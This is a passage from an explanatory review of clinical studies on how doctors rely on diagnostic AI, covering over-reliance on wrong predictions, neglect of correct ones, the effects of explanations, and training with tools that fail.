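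To separate the two groups, researchers need to know what the same clinicians diagnose without AI. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*. Eight Chinese pathologists each examined tissue from 658 cases twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a prediction from the image-analysis model PulmoFoundation and once without it. Their tasks included distinguishing benign from malignant tissue and identifying where a metastatic tumour had started. They were correct 91.7% of the time with the AI and 83.2% without it.

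The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings made with its help. These readings came from 15 cases, each read by all eight pathologists.

| Pathologist's diagnosis when the AI was wrong | Readings |
|---|---|
| Correct | 26 |
| Matched the AI's wrong prediction, but was correct without AI | 12 |
| Matched the AI's wrong prediction, and was also incorrect without AI | 81 |
| Incorrect in some other way | 1 |

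Pathologists adhered to wrong AI predictions in 93 of 120 readings (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the same pathologist also got the case wrong without AI. Only 12 readings, or 10% of the 120, went from correct without AI to incorrect with it. These cases were hard for the pathologists as well as the software, much like the vignettes the software missed in Harada's trial.

However, the 10% figure understates the risk because it includes readings that pathologists would have gotten wrong anyway. Without AI, they were correct in at most 39 of the 120 readings: the 12 in which they gave the AI's wrong diagnosis after seeing it, some or all of the 26 they got right with AI, and possibly the one remaining reading. So they gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in at least 31% of the readings they got right without AI. This rate is uncertain because it depends on so few readings, and because a pathologist may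 change a diagnosis on a second look for reasons unrelated to the AI. In 20 other readings, pathologists were correct without AI and wrong with it, even though they had not adopted a wrong prediction.

Some of the 81 shared mistakes may also be harmful, because a doubtful pathologist whose diagnosis matches the AI's could be less likely to ask a colleague or order another stain. Average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10 with AI, but Guo and colleagues don't report how much it rose when the pathologist and the AI were both wrong.

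The same problem affects the 63% to 80% adherence that Spitzer and colleagues found with the list. Many radiologists might have given those wrong diagnoses without any AI. For example, metastatic carcinoma is an obvious first thought when a patient has tumours in several organs. Random assignment would have evened this out across the three groups if GPT-4 had made the same mistakes in every format. But its mistakes differed between formats, and radiologists are more likely to reach some wrong diagnoses unaided than others.

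The 24 radiologists without AI diagnosed the same patients, so their answers could supply the missing comparison. The list would have had little influence if 60% of them also gave its wrong first diagnoses, but it would have misled many people if only 20% did. The article doesn't give the actual percentage.

### Explaining a prediction without changing it

The dermatology study by Xu's team, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, avoids the main weakness of the radiology experiment. An image classifier made each prediction, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images, then wrote an explanation for it. Every participant therefore saw predictions from the same classifier, whatever kind of explanation came with them.

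In its first experiment, 623 members of the public decided whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar images or the written explanation. On average, AI help raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%.

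| Change in the public's accuracy (percentage points) | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, as they did with Khanna's medical students. When the AI was wrong, written explanations reduced performance significantly more than showing the prediction alone (P = 0.035). Because the AI was usually right, people with written explanations still did best overall.

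On these figures, an AI must be right more than about 58% of the time for its explanations to be worthwhile. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so the two effects cancel out at 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5). This calculation treats all errors as equal, although overlooking a melanoma is far worse than raising a false alarm about a mole, and most of the improvement in the experiment came from recognising moles.

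In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians saw photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three diagnoses for each. This was much harder than the first experiment, and without AI their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. The AI raised that by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and smallest with the written explanation (17.7 points). *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's article for MIT News, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation. That matches the averages, but the 8.1-point difference between the prediction alone and the written explanation was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with the written explanation to 4.4 points better).

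So reading reasons for a prediction did not detectably improve the physicians' accuracy when the prediction came from the same source in every format. This supports the view that the radiologists benefited mainly from better answers. The comparison is imperfect because the physicians were not skin specialists and GPT-4V was explaining another model's prediction.

The written explanations seemed to help physicians judge their own accuracy. With them, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI (P = 0.018 for the difference). But for the public, they weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

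### Whether the physicians really resisted wrong advice

Wrong AI predictions barely changed experienced physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude from this that these physicians are resilient to the AI's mistakes. But their usual accuracy was only 11.5%, so it had little room to fall. Together they saw roughly 380 wrong predictions, about two or three each. At that rate, they would have diagnosed about 44 of those cases correctly before seeing the AI, and probably fewer if the cases that misled the AI were also hard for people.

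A physician could also replace one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, a commission error that the study's measure would not count because accuracy stays the same. A fall in accuracy can therefore understate how often people accept wrong suggestions, just as adherence can overstate the harm. Reporting both, along with the same people's diagnoses without AI, would make the difference clear. The public's accuracy had much further to fall because it started at about 70% on a question with two possible answers, so comparing the two groups directly exaggerates the benefit of experience.

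The comparison with 320 medical students is fairer, because they did the same task as the physicians. The students were more likely to be what Xu and colleagues call "deferential", meaning correct only when the AI was right (P = 0.037). But this label also depends on ability. Someone who knows little dermatology will usually miss the cases the AI gets wrong, even if they ignore its predictions. At a success rate of 11.5%, a person would miss two such cases 78% of the time by ability alone. As this would predict, deferential participants in both experiments had done worse without AI.

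In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, Xu offers a plausible reason why experience should still matter. An expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while a beginner may treat it as part of the evidence. The article also describes the timing of the AI's prediction as a weak point even for physicians. Among those who received written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the prediction first.

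That finding needs some caution because the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either experiment, and the increase in deferential participants was not significant among the public. In the preprint's abstract, the researchers wrote that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. In the published abstract, which Stanford University reproduces on a profile page, they wrote only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

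### Good reasons for wrong diagnoses

A Korean study of chest images is more direct evidence against the idea that reasoning helps doctors notice mistakes. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a trade news report from August 2026, reports that Jiyoung Song's team at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers interpret 100 cases with AI suggestions and reasons. In one set-up, GPT-5 was right 76% of the time, working from radiologists' written descriptions of the images. In the other, GPT-4o worked from the images and was right only 27% of the time, which gave the researchers far more wrong suggestions to study than Spitzer's team had.

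The team also rated the quality of the model's reasons. Better reasons made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71, which would raise an acceptance rate of 30% to 42%). In one case, the model mistook a benign-looking tumour of the lung's lining for synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, and gave reasons that scored four out of five. Four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

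The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad reasons to the same suggestion, so the odds ratios may partly reflect differences between the cases. A wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is easier to defend, and doctors would find it more tempting even without a written argument. Expertise reduced the odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion by almost half (odds ratio 0.54). This result measures whether readers accepted the suggestion itself, which the dermatology result did not, so it is better evidence that experienced readers resist wrong advice.

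## Correct suggestions that doctors do not adopt

Doctors who resist wrong suggestions may also reject correct ones. Even with a complete list, the physicians in Harada's trial failed to adopt the correct diagnosis in 15.9% of their answers. Giving software too little weight is called under-reliance. It is easy to overlook because the doctor usually ends up with the diagnosis they would have made anyway. It also matters more as models improve, because more of their suggestions are correct.

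### Wider lists, similar leading diagnoses

The best evidence that an AI list can widen a doctor's differential comes from a Google study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025). Twenty American internists worked through 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model, AMIE, was a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra medical training. The results first appeared as a preprint in November 2023, so AMIE's accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate current models are.

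Two internists read each case, and each first listed three to ten diagnoses unaided. One then revised their own list using internet search and reference works. The other revised theirs using AMIE, and could also search but rarely did.

| | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list | Median length of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internists unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% | 6 |
| Internists after search | 24.3% | 44.5% | 7 |
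| Internists after AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% | 8 |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% | 10 |

With AMIE, internists included the correct diagnosis in their lists about 7 percentage points more often than with search (P = 0.03), but they ranked it first hardly any more often. The AMIE-assisted lists were longer, but length alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because specialists who did not know where each list came from rated them as more appropriate than the search-assisted lists (4.06 against 3.80 out of 5) and more comprehensive.

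AMIE's 7-point advantage over search may understate its effect. Internists who used AMIE added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, a net gain of 62 cases, or about 21 points. Those who used search added it in 37 and dropped it in 12, a net gain of about 8 points. The AMIE group must therefore have started lower, with the correct diagnosis listed in about 31% of cases against 36% for the search group. A group that starts lower has more room to improve, so the real advantage over search is probably between 7 and 12 points.

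Internists did not drop more correct diagnoses when using AMIE than when using search. In Harada's trial, the software's suggestions seemed to displace the physicians' own ideas, but the answer sheet in that trial had space for only three diagnoses, compared with ten in the AMIE study.

The internists also left some correct suggestions out of their lists. AMIE alone listed the correct diagnosis in 177 cases, while the internists who used it listed the correct diagnosis in 156. If AMIE showed them the same lists it produced alone, they omitted a correct suggestion in at least 21 cases, or 12% of the 177. Lack of space can't be the main reason, because half of their lists had eight entries or fewer.

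McDuff and colleagues interviewed five of the internists and concluded that doctors tended to anchor on their first list, perhaps because the experiment had made them write one. But they also had good reasons to discard suggestions. One internist complained that AMIE drew conclusions from isolated symptoms in complex cases.

### A chatbot that outscored its users

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger gap between a model and the doctors who used it. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT.

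Doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, notes that the confidence interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. Doctors using GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of reaching a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct, but that estimate was also uncertain (0.9 to 4.0).

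The scores can't show whether the physicians saw the right answer and ignored it, because most of the points were not for the diagnosis. On the 19-point scale, which Everett's team later reused, 12 points were for the findings for and against each of three diagnoses. A model fills in such a form thoroughly every time, but a physician with ten minutes per case may not. A researcher had also refined the prompt used when GPT-4 worked alone, while the physicians wrote their own prompts without training. The possible explanations listed in *Augmentation or erosion?* are poor prompting, anchoring and the dismissal of correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of them.

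Later trials were more favourable. *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of a trial by Everett's team, takes the earlier result as its starting point. The team's custom version of GPT-4 brought physicians to within 2 to 5 points of the model's own score. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answering questions about patient management scored higher with ordinary GPT-4 than without it, although the same chatbot had seemed useless for diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions, reports that the physicians using GPT-4 in that trial also took longer and did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

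### How much weight radiologists gave the AI

Researchers can tell whether doctors give AI too little weight only if they know what a doctor believed without it, what information the AI added and how much the doctor's estimate changed. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured all three in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients and estimate the probability of each possible finding, sometimes with the AI's probabilities on the screen. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019. In two of the three versions of the experiment, the same radiologist read the same X-ray with and without the AI.

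The main analysis covered two broad findings, airspace opacity (a shadow in the lung) and an abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest. A finding counted as present if five chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%, so the standard measures agreement with experts rather than whether the patient had a disease.

CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and its own shrank by 18%. Yet their assessments were no more accurate on average, and only 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. Giving them the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

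Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two mistakes. The first is automation neglect, which means giving the AI's evidence less weight than one's own. The second is signal dependence neglect, which means treating the AI's evidence as independent when it partly repeats what one has already seen. Their model of a radiologist's judgment is:

odds with AI = (own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b

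An ideal reasoner has d = 1 and b = 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for the overlap. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias when b is larger than d, a narrower meaning than usual, and automation neglect when b is smaller. In the best-fitting version of the model, d was 0.88, b was 0.26, and the radiologists ignored the overlap.

### A shadow that both have seen

Suppose the man with chest pain has an X-ray. The radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of pneumonia at 50%, which is odds of 1. Since 1 raised to any power is still 1, only the weight on the AI matters here.

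In one version of the story, the AI detects a sign that the radiologist has overlooked. Its prediction is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, and does not depend on the shadow. The odds of pneumonia should therefore rise from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. If the radiologist gives the prediction a weight of only 0.26, the odds rise to 9^0.26, or 1.77:1, a probability of 64%. This underweighting is called automation neglect, and it may well lead the radiologist to dismiss a correct suggestion.

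In another version, the AI displays a 30% probability of pneumonia, and 10% of similar patients have the disease. Taken alone, the prediction raises the odds from 0.111 to 0.429, a likelihood ratio of 3.86. But the prediction is based partly on the same shadow the radiologist saw. If the AI usually gives a higher figure when such a shadow is pneumonia, then 30% is mild evidence against pneumonia. Suppose that, among patients with a shadow like this one, a prediction of 30% is only 0.6 times as common in those with pneumonia as in those without. The radiologist's probability should then fall from 50% to 0.6 / 1.6, or 38%, but a radiologist who ignores the overlap raises it.

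| | Correct probability | Overlap ignored, AI weight of 0.26 | Overlap ignored, full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI detects an overlooked sign | 90% | 64% | 90% |
| AI gives 30% for the shared shadow | 38% | 59% | 79% |

The two mistakes partly offset each other in the bottom row, because the radiologist gives the AI little weight, which limits the error from counting the shadow twice. Persuading this radiologist to trust the AI more would make the probability estimate more accurate in the case of the overlooked sign but less accurate in the case of the shared shadow.

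Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by what ignoring the overlap should do to them.

| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in average error with AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| Moves the right way, possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes almost exactly cancel out, so a more accurate AI could influence the radiologists without improving their average performance. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise argues from theory that extra information cannot make an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average, but can do so for someone who treats overlapping evidence as independent.

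The weight of 0.26 is an average over people and cases. The formula may not describe how anyone reasons, since Kovach and colleagues found that rules without Bayes' theorem fitted their participants better. The radiologists saw separate probabilities from an older image classifier. Clinicians may give more weight to a language model that names a disease and presents reasons for it, as Khanna's medical students did with GPT-4o.

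Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy would be to assign most X-rays to either the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. They caution that this result may not apply to generative AI.

### Both errors in the same doctors

The same group of doctors can reject a language model's correct answers and accept its wrong ones within half an hour. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from Meta's Llama-4 Scout and the passages it cited as evidence from guidelines and a textbook. After judging whether each passage supported the model's answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

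In 171 decisions, the physicians were wrong at first and the model was right, and they adopted its answer in 110 of them (64.3%). In another 48, they were right at first and the model was wrong, and they kept their own answer in 31 (64.6%). These rates are almost identical, but the first situation was more common, so physicians lost 61 correct answers by relying on the model too little and 17 by relying on it too much. They would have been right in 87.5% of decisions if they had always copied the model, and in 94% if they had always known when to follow it.

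That ratio depends on the model being right more often than the physicians. If the model had been wrong more often, abandoned answers would have made up more of the total. The ratio also weights all errors equally. The questions came from examinations and public question banks, not from patients.

What physicians thought of the cited passages was closely linked to both errors.

| | At least one passage seemed to support the AI's answer | No passage seemed to support it |
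|---|---|---|
| Adopted a correct AI answer after a wrong one of their own | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Kept their own correct answer against a wrong AI answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians thus trusted answers more when they looked well supported, whether or not the answers were correct. However, Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the citations, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing the AI's answer. Physicians already inclined to accept an answer may have rated its citations more generously. The figures for wrong answers also come from only 48 decisions.

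A doctor reading a single list can show both automation bias and under-reliance, trusting a wrong suggestion too much and a correct one too little. This can happen because the doctor doesn't know which suggestions are correct and can only judge how convincing they seem. Suppose a man with chest pain has a pulmonary embolism, and the AI lists coronary disease first and pulmonary embolism fourth. His doctor already suspects coronary disease because the pain gets worse with exercise. The AI's agreement feels like a second opinion, but it adds little because the AI has read the same note about exercise. Pulmonary embolism fits nothing the doctor has noticed, so the doctor passes over it.

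### Confidence, seniority and the doctor's own idea

In Agarwal's study, the AI made radiologists more accurate when they had been uncertain, but less accurate when they had been confident that a finding was absent, so the confident radiologists can't have ignored it. Some of this pattern would appear without any AI, because a radiologist who once rated an X-ray as almost certainly clear will tend to give the finding a slightly higher probability the second time. Sorting the cases by the AI's prediction instead avoids this problem, and shows that the AI helped when it gave the finding a very low probability and did harm when its probability was in the middle of the range.

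Kovach's confident participants did not ignore the AI either. This can be consistent with the English and Greek trials, in which a late list rarely changed a diagnosis, because a doctor can lower the probability of coronary disease substantially, from 95% to 70%, and still diagnose it. In studies that count changed diagnoses, that doctor will appear to have ignored the software.

How well doctors' confidence matches their ability may matter more than how confident they are. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the same 227 radiologists, using 15 findings instead of two. With the AI, their accuracy rose by an average of 0.52 percentage points. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were better calibrated, meaning their confidence was closer to their accuracy, gained more, by about 0.49 points for each standard deviation in calibration. Less accurate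 radiologists also gained more after Martin controlled for calibration. The calibration result narrowly loses statistical significance when every radiologist is given equal weight, and it doesn't show that improving someone's calibration would make the AI more useful to them.

Seniority is linked more clearly to commission errors than to omission errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch's team in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI rating.

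| Mammograms rated correctly | AI rating correct | AI rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong ratings from the AI misled experienced radiologists much less often than inexperienced ones, though still often, and the experienced radiologists did no worse when the AI was right. They therefore don't seem to have resisted its errors out of a general distrust of the AI, although they would also have known more of the answers without help. Both groups gave a wrong rating for about a fifth of the mammograms that the AI rated correctly, so even the inexperienced radiologists did not simply copy it.

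Changing the software can also make doctors reject fewer correct answers without making them accept more wrong ones. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a reasoning model with an agentic system, which works through a task in several steps and decides what to do next. Physicians trusted wrong answers from the two at similar rates (27.4% and 23.9%), but they distrusted 52.9% of the reasoning model's correct answers and only 4.6% of the agentic system's. The study probably exaggerates this difference, because it counted an answer as trusted only if physicians ranked it above its competitors, so a correct answer in second place counted as distrusted.

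Doctors' errors in rejecting correct suggestions and accepting wrong ones are most clearly tied to how well a suggestion fits the doctor's own idea, but the evidence is indirect. In the experiments by Kourtidis and colleagues, doctors who found their own diagnosis on the list were less likely to change it, which can preserve wrong diagnoses as well as correct ones. The internists in McDuff's study also reported being attached to their first list. None of these studies randomly varied whether a correct suggestion was surprising or a wrong one was plausible. An experiment that did so, and recorded doctors' probabilities before and after they saw the list, could separate the effect of fit on each error from that of general trust in the software.

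## Training doctors to question AI suggestions

Doctors who accept wrong suggestions and reject correct ones need to get better at telling them apart, and medical educators hope that training will help. Some courses teach doctors about AI in general, including how language models work, how to prompt them and why they make mistakes. Another approach is to let doctors practise with one tool and then show them when they were right to follow it. Researchers have tested doctors who took a general course, but the clearest experiments on practising with a tool that sometimes fails used engineering students and a simulated spacecraft.

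### Twenty hours of instruction about AI

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In summer 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

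Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each one came from. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a marking scheme much like the one in Goh's trial.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
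| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three vignettes for which both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was twice the average, or about 28 points for the score and 37 for the top diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the errors was probably larger. Some of the loss could also have come from under-reliance, because a physician who noticed one error may have started to ignore good advice.

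The trial shows that doctors can take a long course on AI, including how to evaluate its output, and still do much worse when its advice is wrong. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 28, in which case the course halved the loss. The group's next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, can't answer this either, since all 72 participants had also had AI training.

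The trial also had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine two effects. Physicians with flawed advice may have abandoned their own good ideas, which is automation bias, but they also did not get the correct advice that the control group received. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests the second effect could be large. Its 58 physicians, also trained in AI, averaged 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources only, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2).

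That 42.6% is well below the 73.3% that physicians given flawed advice scored in the later trial. It is also below their estimated score of 57% to 62% on just the three vignettes with flawed advice, which assumes that those vignettes were of average difficulty and accounted for all the loss. The comparison is loose, because the vignettes in the two trials may not have been equally hard, but physicians with flawed advice may have done no worse than they would have with no advice.

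The earlier trial's abstract concludes that its results underscore the "critical need for AI education", but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't support that conclusion. Comparing it with Goh's trial, in which American physicians without special training gained only 2 points from GPT-4, doesn't show that the course caused the difference. The Americans scored 74% without AI, so they had much less room to improve. Even after training, the physicians in Pakistan scored 11.5 points below the language model working alone.

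### Asking whether the list is complete

An alternative to teaching doctors about AI beforehand is software that asks them to assess each list as they read it. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu tested this in 2023 with AI Monshin, the Japanese program that questions patients in the waiting room. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, 20 physicians read 20 real patients' histories, each with the program's list of ten diagnoses. For each case, they had three minutes to write up to three diagnoses of their own. Ten of the lists included the correct diagnosis. Half the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they believed the correct diagnosis was on the list.

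Physicians who were asked the question were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for those who were not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 percentage points worse with the question to 4 points better, so the trial makes a large benefit unlikely.

The physicians were also poor at judging the lists. Their 200 answers divided as follows.

| | List included the diagnosis | List omitted it |
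|---|---|---|
| Physician thought the list included it | 87 | 64 |
| Physician thought the list omitted it | 13 | 36 |

The physicians were right about whether a list contained the correct diagnosis 61.5% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Most of their mistakes were accepting incomplete lists as complete, which they did with 64% of the incomplete lists. When they thought the diagnosis was on the list, it was there 58% of the time, hardly better than the 50% for all the lists. Their doubts were more informative, since the diagnosis was missing from 73% of the lists they thought were incomplete, but they doubted only about a quarter of the lists.

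This is fairly direct evidence that an incomplete list can look complete, which Spitzer's team suspected but did not measure. The physicians may have been too optimistic partly because nobody had told them how accurate the program was, but seeing the cases did little to correct their optimism.

Sakamoto and colleagues found that physicians who judged a list correctly were much more likely to diagnose the patient correctly (54.5% against 20.8%, adjusted odds ratio 5.90). They suggest that better judgments about the list could improve diagnosis. Causation could easily run the other way, because a physician who has worked out the diagnosis only has to look for it on the list. Most correct judgments (87 of 123) also came from cases with complete lists, while most wrong ones (64 of 77) came from cases with incomplete lists. Complete lists make the diagnosis easier to reach, and the adjustment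 did not account for completeness.

Asking the question may have increased trust in the software. At the end, physicians who had answered it estimated the program's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group. The true figure for these cases was 50%. With ten physicians in each group, the difference between the estimates was not significant (P = 0.12). But a higher estimate would be expected from physicians who had just judged three-quarters of the lists complete and never found out which of those judgments were wrong.

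The researchers suggest a more specific exercise, in which doctors look for findings that the listed diagnoses do not explain. For a man with chest pain, they would ask which of his symptoms do not fit, instead of whether the list seems complete. Earlier work on doctors' own diagnoses found some benefit from this kind of structured reflection, but little from a general instruction to think again.

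### Learning from what happens to patients

Doctors might also learn a tool's weaknesses by using it and seeing how their patients do. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied this with a treatment instead of a diagnosis. They recruited physicians online and asked them to imagine treating an invented disease with a drug still in development. The physicians saw 60 patients one at a time and knew only whether an AI had supposedly classified each one as highly sensitive to the drug (30 patients) or as having low sensitivity (30 patients). They decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

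The AI's classifications had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, so 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

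| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective drug (correct rating 50)** | | |
| Patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| **Useless drug (correct rating 0)** | | |
| Patients given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 |

Physicians believed the drug worked better in patients the AI called highly sensitive, by 18.5 points in the first experiment and 20.4 in the second. In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians how reliable the AI's classification seemed and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer predicted how often the physicians gave the drug.

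The AI clearly influenced the physicians, but in the first experiment they had little chance of proving it wrong. The average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the "high" patients and 17 of the "low" ones. With so few patients, the gap between the two recovery rates has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so a real difference in sensitivity would have remained quite plausible. Because physicians tended to follow the AI, the average physician also withheld the drug from only about three "high" patients, too few to learn how often such patients recover without it.

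The physicians' ratings are harder to excuse in the second experiment. The average physician treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, and roughly 70% of each group recovered. This was enough evidence to see that the drug was not very effective, yet physicians still rated it at 47 and 68. For the "high" patients, the ratings in both experiments are very close to 70, the percentage who recovered after taking the drug. Many physicians may have judged the drug by how treated patients did, without comparing them with untreated ones.

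Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial, because real doctors have much more information about their patients than an AI's label. But real doctors also get slower and less complete feedback, and the failures of an AI list can go unnoticed in much the same way. A doctor who orders a lung scan only when the list mentions pulmonary embolism will rarely discover the embolisms it leaves out.

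### Practising with a tool that fails

A trainer can avoid this problem by staging the failures and making sure trainees notice them. Engineering psychologists in Berlin tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The software sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check its diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

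Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, warned all 23 engineering students in their analysis that the software could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the software then worked perfectly throughout the practice session. For the others, it missed two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter told them after each block how well they had detected faults.

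In the test that followed, the software handled nine faults correctly and then failed to detect the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% also overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. When the software missed another fault a little later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students who had only heard the warning had apparently learned from the first failure what the others had learned in practice, but most of them had overlooked a fault first.

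On the last fault in the test, the software did sound the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it, with no difference between the groups. Practice with missed faults had taught students to watch for missed faults, but not to question a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory in which students who saw wrong diagnoses during practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the software reported no problem.

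In an AI list, a missing disease is most like an unreported fault, and a wrong first entry is most like a wrong diagnosis. If doctors learn as narrowly as these students did, practice with wrong first entries won't prepare them for incomplete lists.

A single failure may be enough to change behaviour. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 engineering students a similar task. The software made a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session for half of them, and another at the end for everyone. Of the 44 students who had seen the earlier mistake, 2 accepted the later one (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20.4%). The difference was significant (P < 0.03), but its size is very uncertain because only 11 students accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

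Students who saw the early failure also kept checking the software more carefully. Their stated trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they still opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure. A doctor who says they trust a tool again may therefore still be checking it, and a survey of trust would not show this.

Checking did not always protect the students, though. Of the 11 who accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, five had opened every reading needed to detect the mistake. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had just seen, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". A rule that doctors must review the evidence before accepting a suggestion could fail in the same way, because software can record that a doctor opened a test result but not whether the doctor thought about it.

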